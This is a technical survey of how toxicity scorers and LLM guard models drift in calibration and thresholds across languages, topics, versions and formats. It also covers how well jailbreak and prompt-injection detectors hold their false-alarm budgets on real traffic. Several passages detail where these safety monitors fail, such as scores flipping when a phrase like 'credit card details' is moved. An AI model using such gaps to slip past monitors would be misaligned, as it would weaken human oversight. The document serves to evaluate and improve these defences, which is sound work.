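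A threshold can also limit one kind of error but not another. *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (2020) uses 0.7 as one of its thresholds because earlier validation had shown high precision there, so most flagged tweets were in fact adversarial. The paper warns that recall (the true-positive rate) may be low for some forms of abuse. Low recall is tolerable for a researcher collecting clear examples of abuse, but a candidate who used the same threshold to filter out abuse would still see an unknown share of it.

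### The same tweets in German and English

Toxicity scores are hard to compare between languages because people who write in different languages also write about different things. In Nogara and colleagues' sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median score about three times as high as the rest. German speakers might be ruder on Twitter, so the researchers next compared only tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 1.2 million in German and 1.5 million in Italian. Then, to keep the content the same across languages, they machine-translated the German tweets into English and scored them again.

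| Comparison | Median score, German | Median score, other |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets: German-speaking countries and other European countries | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets: German and Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| German vaccine tweets and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, German originals scored higher than their English translations by a median of 0.085. For Italian tweets, the median difference was about 0.01 or less.

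Two findings count against the objection that machine translation cleans up the language, for instance by leaving out swearwords or slang. One is the small difference for Italian. The other comes from a test in which Nogara and colleagues translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and got similar results. Both versions were translations, so any softening should have affected the German too.

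The difference of 0.085 is a median over mostly mild tweets. The gap was much larger for tweets with high German scores, partly because the gap is calculated from the German score. In a simulated moderation policy with a threshold of 0.7, using the German scores removed about ten times more tweets than using the scores of the English translations. Across the thresholds tested, using the German scores removed a median of about 430% more tweets.

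The study used no human labels, so it doesn't show which language had the more accurate scores. But if a tweet and its translation would offend the same share of readers, the two languages' average scores cannot both match that share, because they differ.

Subtracting a constant from every German score would not fix the problem either. More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries took one of a few values, identical to eight decimal places. Recalibration gives tweets with the same score the same new score, so it can't rank them. Nogara and colleagues looked for words or special characters that might explain the repeated values and found none. In *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, an account from a research institute that took part in the study, Lee still describes the cause as unknown.

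Errors in other languages sometimes go in the opposite direction. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a harmless comment by a man who mentions that he is gay scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. A moderator reviewing a multilingual queue from the highest score down would see the harmless German comment long before the Hindi insult.

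### New topics and new definitions

Perspective's performance can also vary widely within the same platform and language, depending on what people use it to detect. Hartmann and colleagues report a study by Gervais and colleagues that tested it on tweets from the US Congress, which human coders had labeled for political incivility. The best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier) at any threshold was 0.33. On the random tweets in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, where annotators labeled toxicity itself, the F1 was 0.63.

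Because 0.33 is the maximum over all thresholds, a strictly increasing recalibration can't raise it, since that leaves the tweets in the same order. The maximum is this low because the ranking mixes too many civil tweets in with the uncivil ones.

A low F1 is weaker evidence of poor ranking when incivility is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil, and a threshold catches 30 of these but also flags 100 civil ones. Precision is 23%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.33. This scorer does much better than chance, and a moderator could use it to decide which tweets to read first. But more than three quarters of the flags would be wrong, so a political scientist could hardly use them to count uncivil tweets.

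Political incivility differs somewhat from what Jigsaw trained Perspective to detect, and a politician can be contemptuous without using a rude word. Hartmann and colleagues list similar failures elsewhere. Perspective misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge, and it gives high scores to comments that quote hateful language to argue against it.

In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) tried to change the topic while keeping the harm constant. They used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts to fit finance, social media, chemical engineering and sports while preserving any malicious intent. Five language models then responded, and the researchers counted the responses that Perspective scored at 0.5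 or higher.

The share of flagged responses fell significantly in all four domains. Mistral-7B-Instruct's share, for example, fell from 5.9% on the original toxic prompts to 0.9% on the finance versions. Gugg and colleagues take this to mean that Perspective is less likely to recognise toxicity in specialised vocabulary.

That may be right, but Perspective was scoring the models' responses, and the responses themselves may have become more polite. A model asked about finance may write like a financial adviser. Nobody labeled the responses by hand, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the scorer got worse or the text got better. In another part of the study, GPT-3.5 summarized the toxic prompts instead of continuing them, and the share of its responses that were flagged rose from 3.2% to 18.1%. Here the text itself probably did become more toxic, because an accurate summary of an insult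 tends to repeat it.

Gugg and colleagues also measured how often Perspective agreed with three other classifiers on the same responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between Perspective and a hate-speech classifier, kappa was 0.33 on responses to RealToxicityPrompts but only 0.08 on responses to ToxiGen, a benchmark of subtler hate speech. Perspective's agreement with the other two classifiers was close to zero. That is less concerning because those two detect whether a model refused or carried out a harmful request, and a model can explain how to do something dangerous in polite language.

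### Scoring the same text again years later

Jigsaw retrained Perspective to fix weaknesses and biases and to keep up with changes in language. It announced updates in a Google group, but warned users that scores might also change without notice. Users couldn't keep using an older version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The published scores dated from before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Gehman and colleagues had built the dataset with 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. After rescoring, the top quarter had about 5,200 sentences and the bottom quarter had 48,600.

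No increasing function can convert all the old scores into the new ones, because the update changed the ranking of some prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 moved the other way. An increasing function could produce either movement but not both, since if it lifted a lower score above 0.5, it would have to keep every higher score above 0.5 too. However, 232 is a small number in a dataset of this size.

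These changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, included toxicity scores for 37 models on prompts from this dataset. Its maintainers scored each model's output only when they added the model, so the table compared scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The models with the lowest toxicity hardly moved.

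The same problem can make a new safety method look better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that had appeared a few months earlier. UDDIA's *expected maximum toxicity*, the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. If a researcher scores a new method in 2023 and compares it with the published figure for an older one, part of the apparent improvement may come from Jigsaw's update.

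Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time, and publishing the texts along with the date of scoring. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers need to rescore every model. Rescoring makes a comparison consistent, but it can't show which version of the scores was closer to human judgment.

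### Replacing Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct support for moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. The archive contains six scores for each text and records the time of each query, but it leaves out the texts, which researchers can get from the original datasets. Researchers can then run a new scorer on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. But they can't use the archive to reproduce a result from 2020 or 2021, because it holds only scores from 2026, and it doesn't cover text outside those 77 datasets.

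A website that has used a threshold of 0.7 for years may want to keep it. In the GitHub discussion, a user of a different toxicity classifier asked about following Perspective's suggested 0.7. Someone replied that it sounded like a good starting point, but the right value would depend on the use and the tolerance for each kind of error.

Suppose a replacement always returns the square of Perspective's score. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and rank texts in the same order. But a text that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.64, so a website with a threshold of 0.7 no longer blocks it. The website would have to lower its threshold to 0.49 to make the same decisions as before. Real replacements are harder to deal with, because they also rank texts differently.

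Many researchers will probably replace Perspective with general language models. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) tested such models on comments from a set of 1.25 million from news sites, each labeled by several crowd raters. The majority label was toxic for 7.6% of the comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, given the same question and the same four options as the raters, from "very toxic" to "not toxic", flagged 22%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. In that sample, Haiku flagged about 65% of the comments that the crowd called toxic and 19% of the others. Because toxic comments were rare, only about one in five of Haiku's flags matched the crowd's label.

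Labels from a language model can also vary between runs. When Haiku relabeled the smaller sample in a later batch, 2.4% of its flags changed, even though the model and the question were the same. This change is much smaller than those in Perspective, but an update to the model could cause larger ones. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name that always points to the latest model, so users of that name face the same risk as users of Perspective.

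### When can we still compare scores?

Toxicity scores can still be useful for comparisons, because different scorers often rank texts similarly. Habibi and colleagues scored US political tweets with Perspective, the open-source classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, and found that the other two's scores correlated strongly with Perspective's. Their main finding, that removing toxic tweets changes the mix of topics people discuss, held with all three scorers. However, Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw, so its agreement with Perspective is not fully independent evidence. A high correlation also doesn't justify reusing a threshold, as the example with squared scores shows.

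*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) measured the incivility of politicians with the language model GPT-4.1, then repeated its analysis with Perspective's average score for each party, country and month. The repeat analysis covered 234 parties in 26 countries. Differences between parties replicated when the comparison stayed within one period and one language. One result about change over time and another about differences between countries did not replicate.

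The paper attributes both failures to Perspective, on the grounds that it scores less widely used languages too low and cannot reliably measure change over time. The evidence on German, Hindi and retraining makes this plausible. But a disagreement between two scorers doesn't show which one is wrong, and GPT-4.1 may also have problems with some languages.

Comparing scores within one domain and one version removes many sources of error. If a scorer gives every party's tweets scores that are 0.1 too high, the differences between parties are still correct. But the error has to be about the same for everything we compare, and Yue found that it can vary even on a single platform. The language models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Haiku called a comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when it recommended that "they" read it.

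The table gives the share of harmless comments that each labeler flagged, according to how many second-person words they contained:

| Labeler | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify, flagging as many comments as the crowd | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Researchers have long asked whether online discussions become more toxic as reply chains get deeper. With each level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Deeper replies contain more second-person words, because they usually address someone. When Yue rewrote "you" in the third person throughout the smaller sample, about two thirds of Haiku's error disappeared.

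Yue then tried a stricter threshold, asking Haiku to rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagging only the highest-rated 7.5% or so, to match the crowd. About a third of the error remained, and toxicity still appeared to rise with depth. Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd slightly better than Google's Gemma 3 did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26, but Gemma correctly showed toxicity falling. A researcher who picked the labeler with the better overall agreement would therefore have got the direction of the trend wrong.

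Haiku also flagged too many comments containing "you" on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. A correction for "you" fitted on forum comments could therefore make the scores worse on chatbot conversations.

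## Do guard models' probabilities hold on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Guard models are better suited than Perspective to scoring chatbot text because their developers train them on prompts and responses. But the text they score can still differ from their training data, since people keep finding new things to ask chatbots, each chatbot answers in its own style, and AI agents now produce long action logs that look nothing like conversations.

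### Why the probabilities sit near 0 and 1

The formula for a guard's probability simplifies to

p(unsafe) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

The probability depends only on the gap between the two label words' logits. A gap of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, 4.6 gives 0.99, and 6.9 gives 0.999.

Fine-tuning tends to widen this gap. Developers train the guard on labeled texts, and the usual penalty for each text is −ln(p), where p is the probability the guard gives the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 when p is 0.90 and 0.010 when p is 0.99, so training can keep reducing it by widening the gaps even after the guard gets nearly all its training texts right. This does no harm on those texts, but on new texts the gaps stay wide while the guard gets more labels wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes the general point that a network can end up overconfident even when its training objective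 rewards true probabilities.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, also blame relying on a single label word. A guard can do well in training by picking up a few telltale phrases, because the training penalty does not depend on the rest of the text. The researchers revealed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time and recomputed the score at each step. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the decision. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard gave a 75.5% probability of "safe" to a prompt consisting of a single space, but 18.2% to a prompt consisting of the word "unsafe".

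Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can give even more extreme scores. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves an operator almost no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold. This is probably because the written reasoning has already settled the verdict before the guard gives it, so the probability measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. Na's own guard, which gives a score without writing anything, had an ECE of 4.3%.

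### Nine guards on twelve datasets

The broadest measurements come from Liu and colleagues, who tested six guards on seven sets of prompts and nine guards on five sets of responses, including one adversarial set that they used for both. This table gives the ECE of three guards on the prompts, using the standard definition based on confidence in the predicted label:

| Prompt dataset | Harmful share | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
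|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 33.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 28.6% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| XSTest | 44% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Aegis | 65% | 29.6% | 33.4% | 12.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 32.6% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 68.1% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Average | | 28.5% | 16.1% | 14.4% |

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and another guard, MD-Judge, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues count anything above 10% as poor. Most of the guards were overconfident, making most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, but MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards were not.

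The averages don't show how much each guard's calibration varies between datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's dataset, so someone who tested it only there might reasonably trust its probabilities, but its ECE on HarmBench was 68.1%.

HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that answered "unsafe" to everything with a probability of 1 would have an ECE of zero on both. A low ECE on these sets therefore gives no information about false alarms, and a high one mostly means that the guard confidently missed harm. If Llama Guard was overconfident throughout HarmBench, it recognised at most 32% of the prompts as harmful. Some of those misses may reflect a difference in policy, since HarmBench includes requests that would violate copyright, which not every safety policy covers.

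Unfamiliar text does not explain all of the error. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 19.7% on WildGuardMix, a test set from its own developers, which was higher than on four of the other six sets.

Good classification doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. On a set of adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at least 86.6% of the decisions were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The rest would have to come from the less usual problem of underconfidence, where decisions are right more often than their confidence implies. If both figures are correct, a company that sent WildGuard's low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would give them a large number of prompts that WildGuard had already classified correctly.

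The same guards were better calibrated on the responses to these adversarial prompts. For the six guards that score both, ECE ranged from 35% to 69% on the prompts and from 12% to 31% on the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the prompts differ more from ordinary text than the responses do.

### Does it matter which model wrote the response?

A guard's calibration may also depend on which chatbot wrote the response. When Liu and colleagues split the adversarial set by chatbot, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples push ECE up, so differences of a few points mean little, but a difference of 39 points is too large to be chance.

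Llama Guard's training responses came from early versions of Llama, which may be why it did best on Llama 2's responses. WildGuard was trained on responses from a wider range of models, but its ECE still varied by 28 points, so variety in the training data doesn't fully solve the problem.

Scores for responses also depend on the prompt more than they should. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with both a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, and WildGuard's was 31 points higher. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, barely changed. If a chatbot started getting more harmful requests and refused them all, some guards would therefore flag more of its responses, even though none were harmful.

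### Are newer guards better calibrated?

Lek and colleagues measured 13 guards on seven datasets that they had kept out of their own guard's training. One of these, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Six of the guards had these ECEs:

| Guard | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% (OpenAI Moderation) |
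| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% (BeaverTails) |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% (PHTest) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% (BeaverTails) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% (OpenAI Moderation) |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% (PHTest) |

Llama Guard 4 was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3. All six guard models were best calibrated on the same dataset, responses to XSTest prompts, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would think any of them was well calibrated.

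LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, turns the usual question around. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it estimates how likely the text would be if the label were "unsafe" and how likely if it were "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit of its score:

p(unsafe) = σ(ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe))

Every word of the text now affects the training penalty, which should make shortcuts less useful. The formula assumes that half of all texts are harmful, so even perfect likelihoods would give probabilities that are too high on ordinary traffic. Lek and colleagues also ran the same model as an ordinary guard that predicts the label, and it classified texts less well. They didn't compare the two versions' calibration, so we can't tell how much of the good calibration comes from the new method.

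Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8%, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. A likely reason is that Lek and colleagues ran the guard in its "strict" mode, which counts its third label, for controversial content, as unsafe. The way a paper treats borderline cases can apparently affect ECE as much as a change of domain does.

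Dedicated guards seem better calibrated than general language models. *Safety-Flag* compared the two on the same items and found that the guards had lower calibration error and fewer false alarms. However, several guards missed more harm in areas that their documentation doesn't cover.

Even a detector with a very low ECE can make many errors on a particular kind of prompt. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested two detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system inside other text. Both had an ECE of about 1.1%, but they flagged 38% and 47% of a set of difficult harmless prompts. Temperature scaling halved the ECE but didn't change either rate, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

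### Correcting a guard with a blank prompt

*Contextual calibration* is meant to remove a guard's bias towards one label, and it needs no labeled data. We first give the guard a blank prompt, such as a single space, and record its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". For each real prompt, we then divide each label's probability by its value for the blank prompt and rescale the two results to add up to 1. This is the same as dividing the odds of "unsafe" for the real prompt by the odds for the blank prompt.

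The correction can change probabilities drastically. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of "safe", so the odds of "unsafe" are 1 to 199, and the correction multiplies every real prompt's odds of "unsafe" by 199. This raises a prompt's probability of being unsafe from 2% to 80%, for example. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, but many cross a threshold of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues report that contextual calibration improved the average ECE on prompts for every guard except WildGuard. But two of their seven datasets contain only harmful prompts, and any correction that makes a guard flag more will look good on those. The last column of this table therefore averages their results over the five datasets that contain both kinds:

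| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | ECE on all seven datasets, before → after | ECE on the five mixed datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
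| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

The correction helped only two of the six guards on the mixed datasets. In the clearest example of the problem, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two harmful-only sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset.

On responses, contextual calibration made the average ECE worse for seven of nine guards. MD-Judge's, which had been the lowest, rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input is a poor stand-in for a long exchange between a user and a chatbot. A blank response is also safe, so a guard is right to give "safe" a high probability, but contextual calibration corrects for this as if it were a bias.

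### The same harm in an unfamiliar format

Pham and colleagues tested the effect of changing the format of the text. An attempt to leak private data, for example, could appear as a direct request, as one step in an agent's log, or in messages between several agents. They used a language model to rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in several such formats, then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on the results to produce a new guard called UniGuard.

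The guard's training includes a penalty for miscalibration. For each text, the penalty compares the guard's confidence with the average probability it assigns to the correct label on other versions of the same case. Suppose the guard's confidence is 0.95 on an agent's log, but it assigns the correct label an average probability of 0.70 on the other versions. The difference of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 by 0.20, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that excess. The penalty for being underconfident by the same amount is half as large, because a company can send uncertain cases to a human.

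The researchers then tested the guard on three benchmarks with agent logs or safety policies that were not in its training data. They also used held-out cases from their own dataset to choose a confidence threshold, requiring the guard to decide at least 80% of those cases itself and refer the rest for review.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, original Qwen3Guard | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
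| ECE, UniGuard without the penalty | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| ECE, UniGuard | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Share decided automatically, without the penalty | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| Share decided automatically, UniGuard | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| F1 on those decisions, without the penalty | 87.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| F1 on those decisions, UniGuard | 75.0% | 67.2% | 82.3% |

The original guard's ECE was between 2% and 9% on familiar kinds of prompts and responses, so here the new formats did cause the miscalibration. The penalty cut the ECE by about 19 to 28 percentage points and hardly changed the F1 over all decisions. Pham and colleagues also tried contextual calibration as an alternative. It helped on these benchmarks but left an average ECE of 15.3%, compared with 7.9% for the penalty.

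It is less clear whether the penalty made the threshold more useful. Without it, the guard decided far fewer cases than planned because its confidence fell on unfamiliar text, which is roughly what we would want. It was also more accurate on the cases it decided. With the penalty, the guard decided close to the planned 80% of cases, but on PolicyGuardBench, declining to decide the least confident 22% raised F1 only from 64.8% to 67.2%. A company might prefer the guard with the penalty if it has few reviewers, or the one without if it worries more about mistakes. To find out which guard's confidence better identifies errors, we would need to compare them at the same share of cases decided.

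UniGuard's training cases are synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that its calibration would survive new kinds of harm.

### Can another model tell when the guard is wrong?

Some companies can't inspect their guard's probabilities because the guard is a commercial service that returns only a decision. Privacy rules may also forbid their staff from reading users' prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's decision was right, given the prompt and the decision. They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, adversarial prompts and harmless text, each time training on 12 and testing on the one left out.

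The three guards were right on only 58% to 69% of prompts, averaged over the datasets. The best estimator was a fine-tuned version of the language model Phi-4, checking the decisions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Its AUROC for telling correct decisions from wrong ones was 0.78. But its ECE, the lowest of all 15 combinations of estimator and guard, was still 0.206. Assuming that GPT-OSS-Safeguard was always right would have given an ECE of 0.307.

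The ranking degraded less than the probabilities did on new data, though not in every case. Phi-4's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.78 for all three guards, but an estimator based on Llama 3.1 reached only 0.55 on Qwen3Guard's decisions, little better than chance. GPT-5.4, given ten examples in its instructions, found errors more reliably than any of the trained models, but it returned only a verdict, not a probability.

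Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which decisions to double-check, and warn against reading them as estimates of a guard's accuracy. With the best estimator for each guard, a company could accept the top-scoring 24% to 36% of decisions with at most 10% of them wrong. But the researchers found these cutoffs using the correct labels for the test data. A company that can't read its users' prompts has no such labels, and with probabilities this far off, it can't set the cutoff from the scores alone.

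## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate on new traffic?

A company that doesn't trust its scorer's probabilities can still choose a threshold if it has a collection of harmless texts. It first decides what share of these texts it is willing to flag, which is its *false-positive budget*. It then scores the texts and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores for a budget of 5%, or the 99th for 1%.

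Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as a quantile:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of {s(x) : x in C}

Here C is the calibration set of harmless texts, s(x) is the score of text x, and α is the budget. The system flags every text that scores above τ. With 200 harmless texts and a budget of 5%, τ is the score that ten of them exceed.

The rule needs no harmful texts, which are often scarce. It uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be probabilities. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds at the 99th percentile for three publicly released prompt-injection detectors and got 0.028, 0.021 and 0.004. If the scores were probabilities, the last threshold would be far too low, because it would block a prompt for a 0.4% chance of being an attack. The false-positive rate also stays the same if only the share of harmful texts changes.

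But the rule works only if the same share of future harmless traffic scores above τ as in the calibration set. Even when both come from the same source, the shares can differ by chance. If ten of 200 calibration texts score above τ, the long-run false-positive rate will usually be between 3% and 9%. With a 1% limit, only two of the 200 texts score above τ, and the range is about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### Curated prompts and real users

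Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors of adversarial prompts, or *jailbreaks*. Most of these detectors read the chatbot's internal activations. The main one, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.

The researchers set each threshold to allow a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts that people sent to chatbots. They did this for four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

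On Dolly prompts outside the calibration set, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. At the top of that range, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would block 272,000 of them instead of the planned 50,000.

Other detectors had the same problem. Of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four chat models, 19 had a false-alarm rate above 5% on ToxicChat, and 19 did on WildChat. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat were higher.

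Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts, so the thresholds were too low for real users. For MTK and a simple probe, part of the reason may be that their harmless reference prompts included other Dolly prompts, which would make text in that style score as especially harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that only measures how unusual the wording is, without reference prompts, also exceeded its allowed false-alarm rate on all four models.

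The small size of the calibration set doesn't explain the false alarms either. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, they got fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. An automatic system had labeled the remaining WildChat prompts harmless, so some of the false alarms may have been correct detections of harmful prompts.

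Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to the other, though not perfectly. So a company without data from its own users would probably do better to set its threshold on another chatbot's traffic than on a tidy set of instructions.

### What resetting the threshold costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using harmless prompts from ToxicChat. This lowered MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

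The detector was no worse than before at telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The threshold at which it caught 96.5% of jailbreaks also flagged far more than 5% of real users' harmless prompts, so the detector never achieved that detection rate with a 5% false-positive rate on real traffic.

The simple probe shows the same trade on every model:

| Chat model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
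|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The detector HiddenDetect on Mistral was the only combination that had stayed under budget on ToxicChat, flagging just 2.6% of harmless prompts. Resetting its threshold to use the full budget therefore raised detection rather than lowering it, though detection was poor at both thresholds, going from 3.7% to 9.4%.

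The losses were much larger when the allowed false-positive rate was lowered to 1%. At that rate, no detector that reads internal activations caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962. AUROC covers all false-positive rates, including those too high to accept in practice, so it can be high even when few jailbreaks score above 99% of harmless prompts.

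### Harmless texts are not all alike

It would be convenient if a threshold always went wrong by about the same factor. A company could then set a budget of 1% in order to get 4%, say. Biswas's results make this look unlikely. The thresholds came from 399 harmless prompts in one dataset, and Biswas applied them unchanged to the harmless texts in three others:

| Detector | Original prompts | Prompts from a jailbreak dataset | Emails and tables | Prompts with suspicious words |
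|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

The rates in the first column are 1% by construction, because the threshold was set on those same prompts. Elsewhere they range from 1.3% to 46%, and the kinds of text that cause many false alarms differ between detectors. ProtectAI's threshold worked well on the harmless prompts from the jailbreak dataset, but the smaller Prompt Guard flagged nearly a fifth of them. On emails and tables, the smaller Prompt Guard flagged 2.7% and ProtectAI flagged almost 40%. A correction factor would have to be specific to both the detector and the kind of text. Finding it would require harmless texts of that kind, which we could use to set a new threshold instead.

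The last column comes from NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. Such prompts may be rare in ordinary traffic, but a company that sells software to security teams could see them often.

For some texts, no threshold is satisfactory. *PIDS-Bench* tested every threshold from 0 to 1 on three injection detectors, and none removed the conflict between catching attacks and letting difficult harmless prompts through. Some of the harmless prompts scored near 1, so a threshold high enough to let them through would let many attacks through too.

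### When the ranking fails as well

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger errors in models that take both images and text. Whether a request to these models is dangerous can depend on the picture. Asking how to serve a dish is fine if the photo shows fresh food but not if the food is spoiled.

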